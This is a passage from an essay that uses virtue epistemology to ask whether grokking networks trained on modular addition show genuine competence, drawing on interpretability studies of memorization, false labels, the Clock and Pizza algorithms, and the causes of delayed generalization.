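The correct answers midway through training are overdetermined, meaning that the algorithm and memory are both at work and either would have been enough alone. Whatever memory contributes goes into the scores every time, unlike a backup, which acts only when the main cause fails. A magnet behind the bullseye that would have drawn in a stray arrow is a backup, and if the arrow flies true and the magnet does nothing, the archer gets full credit.

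A common way to test for a cause is to ask whether the result would have happened without it. When an answer is overdetermined, the network would still have been right with only the algorithm or only the stored answer, so the test oddly implies that neither produced it.

Greco's account, which relies on the salient part of the causal explanation, does little better. He holds that whatever is abnormal is salient, but neither source is abnormal at this stage. The verdict would then depend on the researcher's interests. Someone interested in overfitting would point to memory, and someone interested in the Clock algorithm would point to the circuit.

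Greene objects to relying on salience at all. In his example, an expert poker player calls a bet with a better than 95% chance of winning. The next card puts her behind, but the last card is an ace, which wins her the hand. Her win looks lucky. If the ace had come first, it would have settled the hand and nobody would have worried about the other card, yet in both cases the players had no decisions left to make. Greene concludes that salience explains our judgements about luck, including the mistaken ones, but doesn't justify them. The order of events could mislead us about the network too. It memorizes its training pairs before it forms the algorithm, which may make memory seem to deserve more of the credit. But when the network answers, both contribute to the same set of scores.

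The idea of partial credit suits these answers better. Sosa uses it for cooperative successes, such as a touchdown pass, which comes from the quarterback's competence but manifests the team's competence more fully. The network's scores are largely sums of contributions from many neurons, so we can ask how much of the right answer's lead comes from the algorithm and how much from memory. If the algorithm's contribution was part of the total and would have been enough by itself to give the right answer the highest score, it seems reasonable to say that the answer manifests the competence to add. It also manifests the competence to recall. A philosopher who requires the competence to be *the* explanation of the success would disagree, but step 2 can still hold because it concerns only held-out pairs.

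### Restricted and excluded loss

Nanda and colleagues devised two measures of how well the algorithm and memory each perform without the other. Both first break the logits into waves across the full table of inputs.

- **Restricted loss** is the network's loss when the researchers keep only the key frequencies in the logits (20 wave components, plus a constant) and set the rest to zero. It measures how well the algorithm performs without memory.
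- **Excluded loss** is the loss on the training pairs when the researchers remove the key frequencies and keep everything else. It measures how well memory performs without the algorithm.

Separating the algorithm's contribution from memory's assumes that memory is spread thinly over all the frequencies. This is plausible because a random selection of pairs has no periodic pattern, so no small group of frequencies can capture it.

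Suppose a lookup table scores the right answer 20 points above every other answer on its roughly 3,830 training pairs, and scores all answers equally on every other pair. Its loss on the training pairs is about 2.3 × 10⁻⁷. Removing the key frequencies reduces the right answer's lead by only about 3%, so the excluded loss is also tiny. Keeping only the key frequencies leaves the right answer about half a point above the average. The restricted loss is then about 4.2, close to the 4.73 that results from giving every answer the same probability. A network that ran only the Clock algorithm would have a low restricted loss and an excluded loss of 4.73 or more. If both losses are low at the same point in training, the correct answers on training pairs are overdetermined, because either the algorithm or memory would be enough to produce them.

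The lookup table also shows why loss is a safer measure than accuracy here. Each wave extends over the whole table, so the filter spreads the stored answers to other pairs with the same sum. The correct answer's half-point lead would then appear on nearly every pair, including pairs the lookup table has no entry for. Accuracy after filtering would be almost perfect, even though the table had only memorized answers. The restricted loss is high because the lead is so small.

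Both measures are averages over many pairs, but the filtering produces a new set of 113 scores for each pair. A researcher could therefore check whether the key frequencies alone give 13 the highest score for 55 + 71. However, researchers must identify the key frequencies from the finished network before they can apply the measures to earlier stages.

### Training on false answers

When every training label is true, memory and the algorithm give the same answer on every training pair, so the output doesn't reveal which one produced it. Doshi and colleagues made some of the labels false, so that on those pairs only the algorithm gives the right answer.

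Their main network was simpler than the 2023 transformer. It had no attention, and its single hidden layer contained 500 neurons that squared their inputs. The researchers trained it on half of the 9,409 pairs for addition modulo 97. They replaced the labels of 35% of the training pairs, about 1,650, with numbers drawn at random from all 97 possible answers, so about 17 of the new labels would have been correct by chance. They then varied the strength of the weight decay.

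| Weight decay | Accuracy on held-out pairs | Agreement with training labels | Answers to pairs with false labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Near 100% | Near 100% | Almost always the false label |
| 5 | Near 100% | Between 70% and 90% | Sometimes the false label, otherwise the true answer |
| 15 | Near 100% | About 65% | The true answer |
| 20 | About chance | About chance | No better than chance |

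Without weight decay, the network memorized the false answers in its training data and still answered unseen pairs correctly, so memory and the algorithm can coexist in one network. With weight decay at 15, it gave true answers to pairs whose training labels were false. Its training accuracy fell to about 65% because these true answers counted as errors. Doshi and colleagues call this "full inversion", since accuracy was higher on the held-out pairs than on the training pairs.

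These true answers are even harder to attribute to memory than correct answers on held-out pairs, because anything the network had stored about the pair itself would have favoured a different number. The network might have copied some answers from pairs with the same two numbers in reverse order, but only about a third of those reversed pairs were in the training set with a true label.

At the highest weight decay, 20, the network first reached 100% on held-out pairs and then lost the ability as its weights shrank towards zero. Weight decay therefore favours the algorithm only within limits. The researchers also tried 17 training set sizes and 19 shares of false labels, from none to 90%. With very few training pairs or very many false labels, the network memorized everything and did no better than chance on unseen pairs. With plenty of training data, it overrode some of the false labels even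 without weight decay. Stronger weight decay had a similar effect in one-layer transformers and three-layer networks, neither of which showed full inversion without weight decay.

A network can give a memorized false answer while its algorithm also raises the score of the true one. Doshi and colleagues plotted the logits for four pairs with false labels at weight decay settings of 0, 5 and 15. Each plot had two peaks, one at the false label and one at the true answer. The false label scored higher without weight decay, the two scored about the same at 5, and the false label scored far lower at 15.

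### Removing the memorizing neurons

To find out which neurons were responsible, Doshi and colleagues measured how periodic each neuron's weights were. They broke the weights down into waves and calculated the inverse participation ratio, which is the sum of the fourth powers of the wave strengths divided by the square of the sum of their squares. The ratio is 1 if one wave has all the strength and 1/97 if the strength is spread evenly over all 97. The Clock algorithm needs periodic weights, so its neurons should have high ratios, while neurons that store arbitrary answers should have low ones.

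In the network without weight decay, the neurons fell into two groups, one with high ratios and one with low ratios. When the researchers removed neurons one at a time, starting with the lowest ratios, the network gradually stopped giving the false labels but remained accurate on held-out pairs and on training pairs with true labels. When they started with the highest ratios instead, accuracy on held-out pairs fell, while the network continued to give the false labels.

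Success might be overdetermined on the training pairs with true labels, where the algorithm and memory could each produce the correct answer. The network still answered these pairs correctly after the researchers removed the memorizing neurons, so the algorithm was sufficient for them. When the researchers removed the periodic neurons, accuracy on these pairs fell sooner than recall of the false labels. This suggests that the network had stored the true answers less firmly than the false ones, presumably because the algorithm already supplied the true ones. If so, many of the apparently overdetermined answers depended mainly on the algorithm.

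When the periodic neurons were removed from the network trained with a weight decay of 5, it gave the false labels more often. It had stored some of these labels, but the algorithm outweighed them in its output. At a weight decay of 15, removing the periodic neurons did little to increase the false labels, because few memorizing neurons were left.

Batch normalization, which rescales each neuron's output during training, also led to correct answers, but the memorizing neurons remained. The network learned to reduce their output and amplify that of the periodic neurons. Two networks can therefore give the same correct answers even though one has lost most of its memorized answers and the other has only suppressed them.

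The two groups of neurons did not have entirely separate roles. With little or no weight decay, the neurons with low ratios also helped to cancel the unwanted waves that the algorithm produces. This affected the loss but had little effect on which answer scored highest. Doshi and colleagues also emphasize that the periodic neurons carry out the addition collectively, so an answer can't be attributed to any single one.

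### Crediting individual answers

Later work suggests that memory and the algorithm are often harder to separate than they were in this network. In *Unveiling Memorization–Generalization Coexistence*, Liu and Lu (2026) trained networks with the usual kind of neuron on addition modulo 113, with as many as 80% of the training labels false. At that level the network did poorly on unseen pairs, but its accuracy rose to nearly 100% when the researchers kept only the strongest frequency in each neuron's weights. The discarded part of the weights retained most of the ability to reproduce the false labels. In philosophical terms, the network's competence was masked, meaning that it was present but something else kept it from showing in performance.

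Liu and Lu also tried to divide the network's neurons into one group for the rule and another for memory. This improved accuracy on unseen pairs, but less than filtering the frequencies did. They concluded that the rule and memory are both distributed across the same neurons. In such a network, researchers have to credit a correct answer to patterns of weights that span many neurons, and they can identify those patterns only because they know the algorithm's form.

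The two sources can also depend on each other. In *Reason to Rote*, Du, Mondorf and colleagues (2025) trained a four-layer transformer on ordinary addition of four-digit numbers, with false answers in 5% of the training data. One false item was 3012 + 2473 = 7143 (the true sum is 5485). The trained network reproduced the false answers almost perfectly. They then decoded the first digit of the answer from the network's intermediate layers. Just before the final layer, the decoded digit matched the true sum for about half of the pairs with false labels, and matched the false answer for only about 10%. After the final layer, it matched the false answer for nearly all of them. The network had apparently worked out part of the true answer before producing the memorized one.

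In a second task, which required chaining two facts about people, Du and colleagues found that the parts of the network involved in reasoning lay almost entirely within the parts involved in recalling false answers. Removing the intermediate result of the reasoning also made recall worse. If the same holds in other networks, an answer that counts as recalled may partly depend on the network's competence in calculating, so memory and the algorithm are not always mutually exclusive sources.

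Researchers can still assign credit for many individual answers in small modular addition networks. If a network gives the true answer to a pair that had a false label, the credit goes to the algorithm. The algorithm also gets credit for a correct answer on a held-out pair late in training, provided that the right answer ranks first when only the key frequencies are kept and no longer does when they are removed. Correct answers midway through training can be credited to the algorithm only in part at most, and the split between algorithm and memory is uncertain where the same weights serve both. An isolated correct answer before generalization should not be credited to the algorithm unless someone can show that a partly formed version of it produced the answer.

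A held-out test establishes most of step 3, but it cannot show that the answers come from the basis described in step 1, or how the network handles its training pairs. Doshi and colleagues' networks with weight decay at 0 and at 15 would both pass, although one gives false answers to more than 1,600 training pairs and the other corrects them. A network can also have the competence and still fail the test, as happened when Liu and Lu made 80% of the labels false.

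## Whether it matters that the ability appeared late

The network began to answer held-out pairs correctly thousands of epochs after it had fitted its training pairs. This delay might support the case for competence in two ways. It might be evidence of competence, because it lets us compare the same network before and after it could add. It might also help make the later answers creditable, if an ability acquired slowly belongs to the network more fully than one acquired at once. But the delay could help researchers detect a competence without making its exercise any more creditable. Testing either claim requires examining why the delay occurred and what happened during it.

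### Three phases of training

Nanda and colleagues divided the training of their main network into three phases, mainly using restricted loss (the loss when only the key frequencies are kept in the logits) and excluded loss (the loss on training pairs when only those frequencies are removed).

| Phase | Epochs | Held-out loss | Restricted loss | Excluded loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memorization | 0 to 1,400 | High | High | Falls |
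| Circuit formation | 1,400 to 9,400 | High | Starts to fall | Rises |
| Cleanup | 9,400 to 14,000 | Drops suddenly | Keeps falling | Levels off |

During the 8,000 epochs of circuit formation, loss stayed low on the training pairs and high on the held-out pairs, so the ordinary measures showed almost no sign of change. But excluded loss rose, which showed that the network relied more and more on the key frequencies to answer its training pairs. The sum of the squared weights also fell, which suggests that weight decay was driving the change. Held-out accuracy jumped only in the cleanup phase, when this sum fell sharply as the network lost its stored answers.

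The other four networks of the same design went through the same phases. All five finished memorizing by about epoch 1,400, but circuit formation and cleanup came at different times in each.

### Masked competence at epoch 9,000

At epoch 9,000 the network still did badly on held-out pairs, although its circuit had largely formed. Whether it was already competent depends on how we treat an ability that does not show in performance. Philosophers discuss such cases as masked dispositions. For example, thick packing keeps a fragile glass from breaking when someone drops it, but the glass is still fragile. Having a masked disposition is different from not having acquired it yet. A gagged French speaker and a student in his first week of lessons both fail to order a meal in French, but the student fails because he has not learned the language.

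One way to tell these cases apart is to remove only the suspected mask. Nanda and colleagues came close to this by keeping only the key frequencies in the logits at each stage of training. Accuracy rose earlier in training than it did in the unaltered network, and they concluded that the network learns to generalize before it removes the noise. But as the lookup table example showed, this filter can also make a network that has only memorized look as if it can add.

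Excluded loss is better evidence. If the network had still been answering its training pairs from memory, removing five frequencies would have done little harm. Excluded loss levelled off from about epoch 9,400, so by epoch 9,000 removing them must have done nearly as much harm as it did later. On this evidence, the network was more like the gagged speaker than the student. The comparison isn't exact, because restricted loss kept falling during cleanup, so the circuit was still improving while the stored answers disappeared.

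Sosa's division of a competence into seat, shape and situation allows a more precise answer. At epoch 9,000 the seat of the competence was largely in place, but the network, like the drunk driver, was not in the right shape to use it, because stored answers in the same weights distorted its scores. On this account, being in shape requires more than running with the weights intact, which the network did at every epoch.

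Part of the network can count as a mask, even though the packing that masks a glass's fragility lies outside the glass. Stage fright lies within a good pianist and can ruin her recital, yet nobody concludes that she cannot play. A more serious difficulty is that the circuit formed gradually, so no single epoch marks when the network acquired the competence. At epoch 2,000, the network may well have been more like the student.

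### Recovering the algorithm from failing networks

In the March 2026 study, Swaroop looked for the algorithm in networks that were failing. The networks had one hidden layer of 256 neurons and trained on 30% of the pairs for addition modulo 97. In most neurons, the weights on the first number, the second number and the possible answers each formed a regular wave. The phase of a wave determines where its peaks fall, and in these neurons the phase of the output wave equalled the sum of the two input phases. At the lowest frequency, a neuron whose input weights peak at 20 and 30 therefore most strongly supports the answer 50. Many such neurons together can add any two numbers.

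To extract the algorithm, Swaroop took one frequency and three phases from each neuron and discarded everything else about its weights. He then built a new network without biases (constant terms added to the neurons' inputs), using ideal waves of equal height with those frequencies and phases. The table shows the average accuracy on held-out pairs across 15 random starting points.

| Source of the frequencies and phases | Accuracy of the original | Accuracy of the rebuilt network |
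|---|---|---|
| True labels, end of training | 99.98% | 99.9% |
| True labels, on first reaching 99% training accuracy | 0.00% | 85.2% |
| 30% false labels, end of training | 0.40% | 95.8% |
| 30% false labels, on first reaching 99% training accuracy | 0.10% | 67.6% |

The figures quoted earlier, 0.40% and 95.8%, come from networks that trained on many false labels and never generalized, so they do not describe an ordinary network shortly before grokking. The second row covers that case. Networks with true labels went from 0% to 85.2% when they had just memorized their training pairs.

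The failing networks probably did worse than guessing because the number 55 appears with each possible answer exactly once in the whole table. If a network learns to associate 55 with the answers it has seen alongside it, the right answer to a held-out pair containing 55 is never among them, so the association would make the network less likely to give that answer.

One objection is that the rebuilding supplied part of the competence. The rebuilt networks had cleaner waves than the originals, all of the same height, and the three waves in each neuron shared a single frequency. When Swaroop built networks of the same width from scratch, with random input phases and each neuron's output phase set to the sum of its input phases, they averaged 98.5%. The rebuilding therefore needed little from the trained networks beyond the right relation between their phases.

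But that relation had to come from the trained networks, since the same procedure applied to random weights gave an accuracy of about 1%. Swaroop also repeated the rebuilding with the networks' learned heights and biases. For networks that had just finished memorizing, accuracy was then between 37% and 63%, depending on the share of false labels, down from roughly 67% to 86%. These lower figures are a fairer estimate of what the networks contained, although the procedure still replaced the learned waves with ideal ones.

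Rebuilding is closer to repairing an ability than to uncovering one. Suppose a student uses the right method but makes many slips, and a teacher gets the right answers by following the same method carefully. The student deserves credit for the method but not for the teacher's answers. Similarly, Swaroop's results show that a network can contain much of the basis for addition soon after memorizing its training pairs, but not that it already had a competence that would succeed 85% of the time without interference from the stored answers.

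### Why the delay occurs

In *Explaining Grokking Through Circuit Efficiency*, Varma, Shah and colleagues (2023) offer an influential explanation of the delay. They call a circuit efficient if it produces high scores for the right answers with small weights. A memorizing circuit has to store each training pair, so it becomes less efficient as the training set grows, while an adding circuit stays equally efficient. If the training set is large enough, the adding circuit is more efficient, and weight decay favours it. The network still memorizes first because the memorizing circuit is quicker to learn. Nanda and colleagues had offered a similar explanation, which they labelled as speculation.

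Varma and colleagues used this account to make a surprising prediction. Below some critical number of training pairs, memorizing should be more efficient than adding, so a network that can already add should lose the ability if it continues training on too few pairs. They tested this by retraining grokked networks on smaller sets, and held-out accuracy fell from nearly perfect to low, an effect they called "ungrokking". Networks trained on roughly the critical number of pairs sometimes generalized late and only partially. The loss of the ability is strong evidence for the account, because a slow search for the adding circuit would not explain why the network loses that circuit after finding it.

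In *Grokking as the Transition from Lazy to Rich Training Dynamics*, Kumar, Bordelon and colleagues (2024) offer a different explanation, based on a network's features, the input patterns to which its neurons respond. They argue that a network may first fit its training data by reweighting the more or less random features it started with, which is called "lazy" learning. If those features suit the task badly, the network does not yet generalize. Later, in the "rich" phase, the features themselves change to suit the task, and held-out performance improves. They demonstrated such a delay in a small network trained on a different task without weight decay (a penalty on large weights), so this explanation does not depend on it.

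In February 2026, He and colleagues proposed a third explanation, which starts with a competition between frequencies inside each neuron. A neuron's random starting weights contain some of every frequency. Each frequency grows at a rate that depends on its strength and on how close the phase of the output wave is to twice the phase of the input wave. (Swaroop found the same relation, but here the two numbers share one set of input weights.) An early lead compounds, so one frequency comes to dominate the neuron. He and colleagues compared this process to a lottery and proved that it occurs in neurons that square their input and start with small weights.

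The competition determines which frequency each neuron ends up with, but it doesn't by itself explain the delay. He and colleagues attribute the delay to the opposing effects of loss reduction and weight decay. They trained a network on 75% of the table for addition modulo 23. As it memorized, one frequency began to dominate each neuron, but traces of the others remained and helped the network fit its particular training pairs. Weight decay then pruned these traces while the dominant frequencies grew, and held-out loss fell sharply. From about step 10,000, weight decay slowly removed what was left.

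On all three accounts, the ability appears late because the network learns to fit the training data faster than it develops features suited to addition. The accounts differ on what the network contains in the meantime. On the circuit efficiency account, one circuit replaces another. According to He and colleagues, the memorizing network already has an impure version of the final solution, and Swaroop's results support this. Nanda and colleagues reported that the final key frequencies were unused during memorization, which need not contradict Swaroop's results. Nanda and colleagues measured what contributed to the scores, while Swaroop looked for patterns in the weights, and a pattern can be present before it affects the answers.

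The accounts also differ on how the size of the weights changed. In Nanda and colleagues' network, the weights shrank throughout circuit formation and cleanup, as one would expect if a circuit that needs smaller weights were replacing one that needs larger weights. In He and colleagues' network, the weights were still growing when held-out loss fell sharply, and they shrank only in the final stage. The two networks differed in design, modulus, share of data used for training and weight decay, so any of these could explain the difference, and the delay may not have the same cause in every network.

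### Grokking without weight decay

The networks of Nanda and colleagues needed weight decay or some other regularization (a training pressure that favours simpler solutions) to generalize. In a typical run without weight decay, excluded loss never rose, which suggests that the circuit never formed and so the network had no masked competence. Dropout, which switches off random neurons during training, could replace weight decay, but a penalty on the absolute size of the weights could not.

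Stronger weight decay shortened the delay. The paper's text gives average delays of about 3,000 epochs at a strength of 0.3 and 20,000 at 3.0, but these figures seem to be swapped, since weaker weight decay slows grokking according to both the same passage and the plot caption. With a modulus of 53, networks never generalized at a strength of 1 but did at 5. Nanda and colleagues suggest that a table this small is easy to memorize, so it takes a stronger penalty to favour the algorithm. The work of Varma and colleagues suggests that the failed runs may instead have been too short. Weight decay penalizes both circuits, so a stronger penalty should speed up the change without altering which circuit the network ends up using.

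Other networks have grokked without weight decay, as in the million-step run of Power and colleagues. Thilak and others (2022) observed grokking without explicit regularization alongside "slingshots", which are repeated instabilities in training. Nanda and colleagues suggest that slingshots may act as a hidden form of regularization. This could account for some cases, but slingshots arise with adaptive optimizers, which adjust the step size for each weight, and Gromov (2023) reported grokking with plain gradient descent and no regularization. Swaroop notes that periodic weights appeared in those networks too.

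Cleanup is not always necessary either, since some of Doshi and colleagues' networks kept their false answers and could still add. So stored answers hide the ability to add in some networks but not in others.

### Enough data removes the delay

The amount of training data matters at least as much. Nanda and colleagues trained one-layer networks on different fractions of the addition table modulo 113, with the following results.

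| Share of pairs in training | Course of training | Variance in the logits that the algorithm explains |
|---|---|---|
| 10% and 20% | No generalization within 40,000 epochs | |
| 30% (main network) | Delayed generalization | 95% |
| 40% | Delayed generalization | 94.9% |
| 50% | Delayed generalization | 91.2% |
| 60% | No delay | 96.4% |
| 70% | No delay | 99.0% |
| 80% | No delay | 63.9% |
| 90% | No delay | 98.6% |

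In networks trained on 60% or more of the pairs, loss on training and held-out pairs fell together. These networks still learned a version of the Clock algorithm, and in three of the four cases it described them better than it described the networks that generalized late. In the exception, the network trained on 80% of the pairs, single waves still explained about 94% of the variance in the signals that the output map read from the neurons. The results include only one network for each share above 30%, so the differences between networks may be partly due to chance, but they don't suggest that a delay produces a better circuit.

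The modulus also matters. With a modulus of 401, networks generalized at once when trained on 20% or 30% of the table and never generalized when trained on 5% or 10%. Yet 10% of that table is about 16,000 pairs, four times as many as the main network trained on, so the number of pairs alone doesn't determine whether a network will generalize. The delay can also disappear in ordinary addition. Nanda and colleagues found no gap between training and held-out loss when they trained a network on five-digit sums and drew new ones at every step, but the network grokked when they restricted it to 700 examples.

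The size of the network also affects the delay. Kam, Cadet and colleagues (2026), in *Algebraic Representability as the Limiting Regime of Grokking*, trained networks on modular addition with a bottleneck, a narrow layer that limits how much information about the inputs gets through. With a width of 1 or 2, the network could not fit its training pairs. At 4 or 8, it memorized them but did not generalize within 50,000 steps. At 16, it generalized about 15,000 steps after memorizing, and at 128, about 5,250 steps after.

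### The delay as evidence of competence

The delay provides a useful comparison because the same network, with the same design and training pairs, goes from failing on held-out pairs to answering nearly all of them correctly, while its training accuracy stays at 100%. So neither the design nor success on the training pairs can account for its later success on held-out pairs. The delay also let Nanda and colleagues watch the circuit form over thousands of epochs while ordinary performance stayed much the same.

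But the sudden jump in accuracy makes the change inside the network look larger than it was. The basis for adding was largely in place by epoch 9,000, and in Swaroop's networks much of it was there as soon as memorization was complete, so the comparison is not between a network without the competence and the same network with it.

A late rise in accuracy is not sufficient evidence of competence in addition either. During memorization, the accuracy of He and colleagues' network on held-out pairs rose from almost zero to about 70%. The network's design treated 5 + 9 and 9 + 5 identically, and it was right only on held-out pairs for which the training set contained the same numbers in reverse order.

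A delay isn't necessary either. A researcher could get a similar comparison from two networks, one trained on 20% of the pairs and the other on 60%, or from ungrokking, where success comes first and failure later. The network trained on 60% never went through a long period of failure, but researchers can still inspect its weights and apply the same ablations. Inspection matters more for this network because about 60% of its held-out pairs have a mirror image in the training set, so high accuracy rules out less than it does for the main network. The first claim is therefore true only in the modest sense that the delay makes the competence easier to study. The main evidence comes from the circuit and from what happens when researchers alter it.

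### The delay and credit

The second claim is weaker. If the delay were part of what makes an answer creditable, a network trained on half the pairs could earn credit for its answer to 55 + 71, while one trained on 60% could not, even though both add by a version of the same algorithm. We accept that two archers' shots can manifest a skill equally even if one archer needed ten years to acquire it and the other needed a summer. Attributability depends on whether the competence produces the success when the performer acts, and a network's answer depends only on its input and its current weights.

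Any extra admiration we might feel for the archer who learned more slowly is a matter of praise, which Riggs separates from attributability. The network's delay is a weak reason even for praise, because it is a poor guide to difficulty or effort. Researchers can shorten it by strengthening the weight decay, adding training pairs or widening a bottleneck.

Kam and colleagues studied networks that learned modular addition without having another solution to give up. This matters because a defender of the second claim might argue that the late network achieved something extra by giving up a solution that already worked on its training data. Kam's networks received each number as a point on a circle and raised a weighted sum of the two points to a fixed power. With the power set to two, squaring the sum multiplies the points together, which adds their angles. Whatever its weights and number of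 neurons, such a network could produce only combinations of three fixed patterns, so it could not store arbitrary answers. It learned plain addition modulo 97 with almost no gap between training and held-out accuracy.

In that experiment the researchers had supplied the circle, so much of the competence was arguably theirs. They then had the networks learn positions for the numbers themselves, starting from random ones. The networks learned 38 of the 39 tasks, including plain addition, and in most cases training and held-out accuracy still rose together. A network that cannot memorize may seem to deserve less credit for not memorizing, because its design may have determined the result. This concern doesn't apply to the ordinary transformers trained on 60% of the pairs, which could have memorized them.

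A competence has to be a stable disposition, so the delay might still matter if it made the ability more stable. The retraining experiments do not suggest that it does, since networks that had generalized after a long delay lost the ability when they continued training on too few pairs. On the circuit efficiency account, whether an ability survives further training depends on how much data that training uses, not on how long the ability took to appear. Losing the ability does not remove any credit for earlier answers, just as an archer's decline in old age does not make her past hits lucky.

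## Which competence the network has and how far it reaches

According to the argument, the network is competent at adding modulo P. But its correct answers also fit other descriptions, and another network could give the same answers by a different method. We can credit an answer to a competence only if we say which competence it is and what its limits are.

### The generality problem

When the network of Nanda and colleagues answers 20 + 30 with 50, the answer is correct as a sum modulo 113, as an ordinary sum, and as a sum modulo 97. But the network's reliability depends on which of these sums we take it to be computing.

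| Description of the task | Pairs in the task | Share the network gets right |
|---|---|---|
| Adding numbers from 0 to 112 modulo 113 | 12,769 | Nearly all |
| Ordinary addition of numbers from 0 to 112 | 12,769 | About 50.4% |
| Adding numbers from 0 to 96 modulo 97 | 9,409 | About 50.5% |
| Ordinary addition where the sum is at most 112 | 6,441 | Nearly all |

The network gets about half of ordinary sums wrong because they are larger than 112, the largest number it can output. It gives the right sum modulo 97 only when the two numbers add up to less than 97.

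Epistemologists call this the generality problem. It first arose for reliabilism, the view that a belief is justified if it comes from a reliable process. Suppose someone recognizes a heron at dusk. We can describe the process she used as eyesight, which is generally reliable, as eyesight in poor light, which is less reliable, or as recognizing a large, familiar bird by sight, which may be reliable even in poor light. Reliabilists have to say which description determines whether her belief is justified. Virtue epistemologists face the same problem, because a competence is also a reliable disposition.

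The last row of the table shows that reliability alone cannot determine which competence the network has. The network is as reliable at ordinary sums up to 112 as at addition modulo 113, but its circuit handles 20 + 30 and 55 + 71 in the same way, so a description that covers only the first sum is too narrow. This suggests looking for the widest task on which a single basis explains the network's success. To do that, we need to know how much the basis varies between networks and on which inputs it stops working.

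### The Pizza algorithm

Zhong and colleagues showed that the basis can vary. They trained two one-layer transformers on addition modulo 59, one with ordinary attention and one with attention weights held constant, so that attention could not multiply the two inputs. Both networks placed the numbers on circles, but only the one with ordinary attention appeared to use the Clock algorithm. Zhong and colleagues called the other network's method the Pizza algorithm.

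The method uses the midpoint of a straight line drawn between two numbers on a circle. On a clock face with 0 at the top, the pairs 0 and 4, 1 and 3, and 6 and 10 all add up to 4 modulo 12, and their midpoints all lie on the line through the centre that joins 2 to 8. Every other sum has its own line through the centre, so the network can identify the sum by finding which line the midpoint is on. The points closest to each line form two opposite slices of the circle, like slices of a pizza.

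With w again standing for the size of one step round the circle, the algorithm has four stages:

1. The embedding matrix places a and b on a circle, as in the Clock algorithm.
2. The network averages the two positions. The midpoint has the coordinates cos(w(a − b)/2) · cos(w(a + b)/2) and cos(w(a − b)/2) · sin(w(a + b)/2).
3. The MLP layer doubles the midpoint's angle, which gives |cos(w(a − b)/2)| · cos w(a + b) and |cos(w(a − b)/2)| · sin w(a + b).
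4. The final weights give each candidate c the score |cos(w(a − b)/2)| · cos w(a + b − c).

Doubling the angle in stage 3 brings the two ends of each line together. On the clock face, 2 doubles to 4, and 8 doubles to 16, which is also 4. The network can do this without multiplying, because |cos t| − |sin t| approximates cos 2t to within about 0.17 for every angle t. Two ordinary neurons can together compute an absolute value if one passes on positive sums and the other passes on negative sums with the sign reversed. The trained network used a more complicated version of this approximation.

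The score differs from the Clock algorithm's only by the extra factor |cos(w(a − b)/2)|, which is the midpoint's distance from the centre. This factor is a weakness because it is zero when a and b are opposite each other. On a clock face, for example, the midpoint of 1 and 7 and the midpoint of 2 and 8 are both at the centre, so the network can't distinguish their sums, 8 and 10. With an odd modulus, no two numbers are exactly opposite, but nearly opposite pairs get very low scores, so small errors can change which answer scores highest.

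Using several circles helps because two numbers that are nearly opposite on one circle may be close together on another. The constant-attention network had three main circles, with frequencies 17, 3 and 44. For 5 + 15, the extra factor is about 0.93 on the first circle, 0.03 on the second and 0.13 on the third, so the first circle provides nearly all the evidence for the answer. For 10 + 10, which also equals 20, the factor is 1 on all three. If the circles have equal weight, 20 scores about 1.06 higher than the best wrong answer for 10 + 10, but only about 0.16 higher for 5 + 15. With the Clock algorithm, the difference would be about 1.06 for both sums.

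### How the two networks differ

Zhong and colleagues used several measures to tell the methods apart.

| Measure | Constant attention | Ordinary attention |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient symmetry | 99.37% | 33.36% |
| Distance irrelevance | 0.17 | 0.85 |
| Accuracy with three circles kept | 91.4% | 100% |

Gradient symmetry measures how similarly the scores respond to small changes in the two numbers' embeddings. The Pizza algorithm's averaging treats the two numbers alike, so it should give a value near 100%, while the Clock algorithm's multiplication generally gives a lower one. Distance irrelevance measures how much the right answer's score varies among pairs whose numbers are equally far apart. It is low when the distance between the numbers largely determines the score, as the Pizza formula implies.

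The researchers also kept one circle at a time in the constant-attention network's embeddings and compared its logits with both formulas. The Pizza formula explained about 99% of the variance for each circle, and the Clock formula about 75%. Because the formulas share a factor, the Clock formula would explain about 80% of the variance even for a network that ran the Pizza algorithm perfectly, so the 75% figure is not evidence that this network partly used the Clock algorithm.

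With only one circle kept, the constant-attention network got 32.8% of sums right, and its accuracy dropped to zero at particular distances between the two numbers, as the formula predicts. With three circles it got 91.4% right according to the main text, although a footnote gives 99.7% for what seem to be the same three. The network's embeddings also contained three fainter circles, each paired with a main one, and numbers nearly opposite each other on a main circle were close together on the fainter one. The network got 16.7% of sums right with only the fainter circles and every sum right with all six.

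Zhong and colleagues also trained many networks with attention partway between constant and ordinary, and found a fairly sharp switch from Pizza to Clock as the share of ordinary attention rose. In wider networks, the switch occurred at a larger share. Some networks near the boundary may have used one algorithm on some circles and the other on the rest.

Among networks that answered every held-out pair correctly, only 34% of one-layer networks and between 6% and 12% of deeper ones met the researchers' strict standard for circular embeddings. Some of the others arranged the numbers along a line or a three-dimensional curve, and Zhong and colleagues left analysis of these networks for later work.

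The Clock and Pizza networks may have the same competence even though they use different methods. Two people can both be good at adding even if one works from the left and the other from the right, and even if they make mistakes on different sums when tired. Both networks get every sum right when intact. The clearest differences in accuracy appear only after researchers remove circles, and in Sosa's terms a network missing most of its circles is no longer in the right shape to use its competence.

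### One procedure behind both algorithms

In *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, McCracken and colleagues argue that Clock and Pizza are not fundamentally different methods and that both carry out an approximate version of the Chinese Remainder Theorem.

The exact theorem lets us replace one large modular sum with several smaller ones. Take 55 + 46 modulo 91, where 91 = 7 × 13. Dividing the numbers by 7 leaves remainders of 6 and 4, which add up to 3 modulo 7. Dividing them by 13 leaves 3 and 7, which add up to 10 modulo 13. So the answer must be on both the list 3, 10, 17, 24 and so on, and the list 10, 23, 36 and so on. The only number below 91 on both lists is 10. Mathematicians call each such list a coset.

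This method doesn't work for a prime modulus such as 113, which has no factors other than 1 and itself. But numbers that lie close together on one of the network's circles can play a similar role, and McCracken and colleagues call such a group an approximate coset. At frequency 14, neighbours on the circle are eight apart, so the group around 13 is 110, 5, 13, 21 and 29. At frequency 35, neighbours are 42 apart, and the group is 42, 84, 13, 55 and 97. The network gives high scores to both groups, and only 13 belongs to both. This is the interference between frequencies described earlier, but describing it this way doesn't specify how the network finds the position of the sum.

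The approximate theorem also explains why the networks use so few frequencies. McCracken and colleagues prove that a number of frequencies proportional to the logarithm of the modulus is enough to separate the right answer from the rest. For a modulus of 113, their formula implies that four randomly chosen frequencies will give the right answer a lead of more than 0.4 over every other answer at least half the time. When they trained Clock, Pizza and simpler networks with moduli of very different sizes, the number of frequencies grew roughly as predicted. Networks trained on addition modulo 66, which unlike 113 is not prime, favoured frequencies that sort the numbers into exact cosets.

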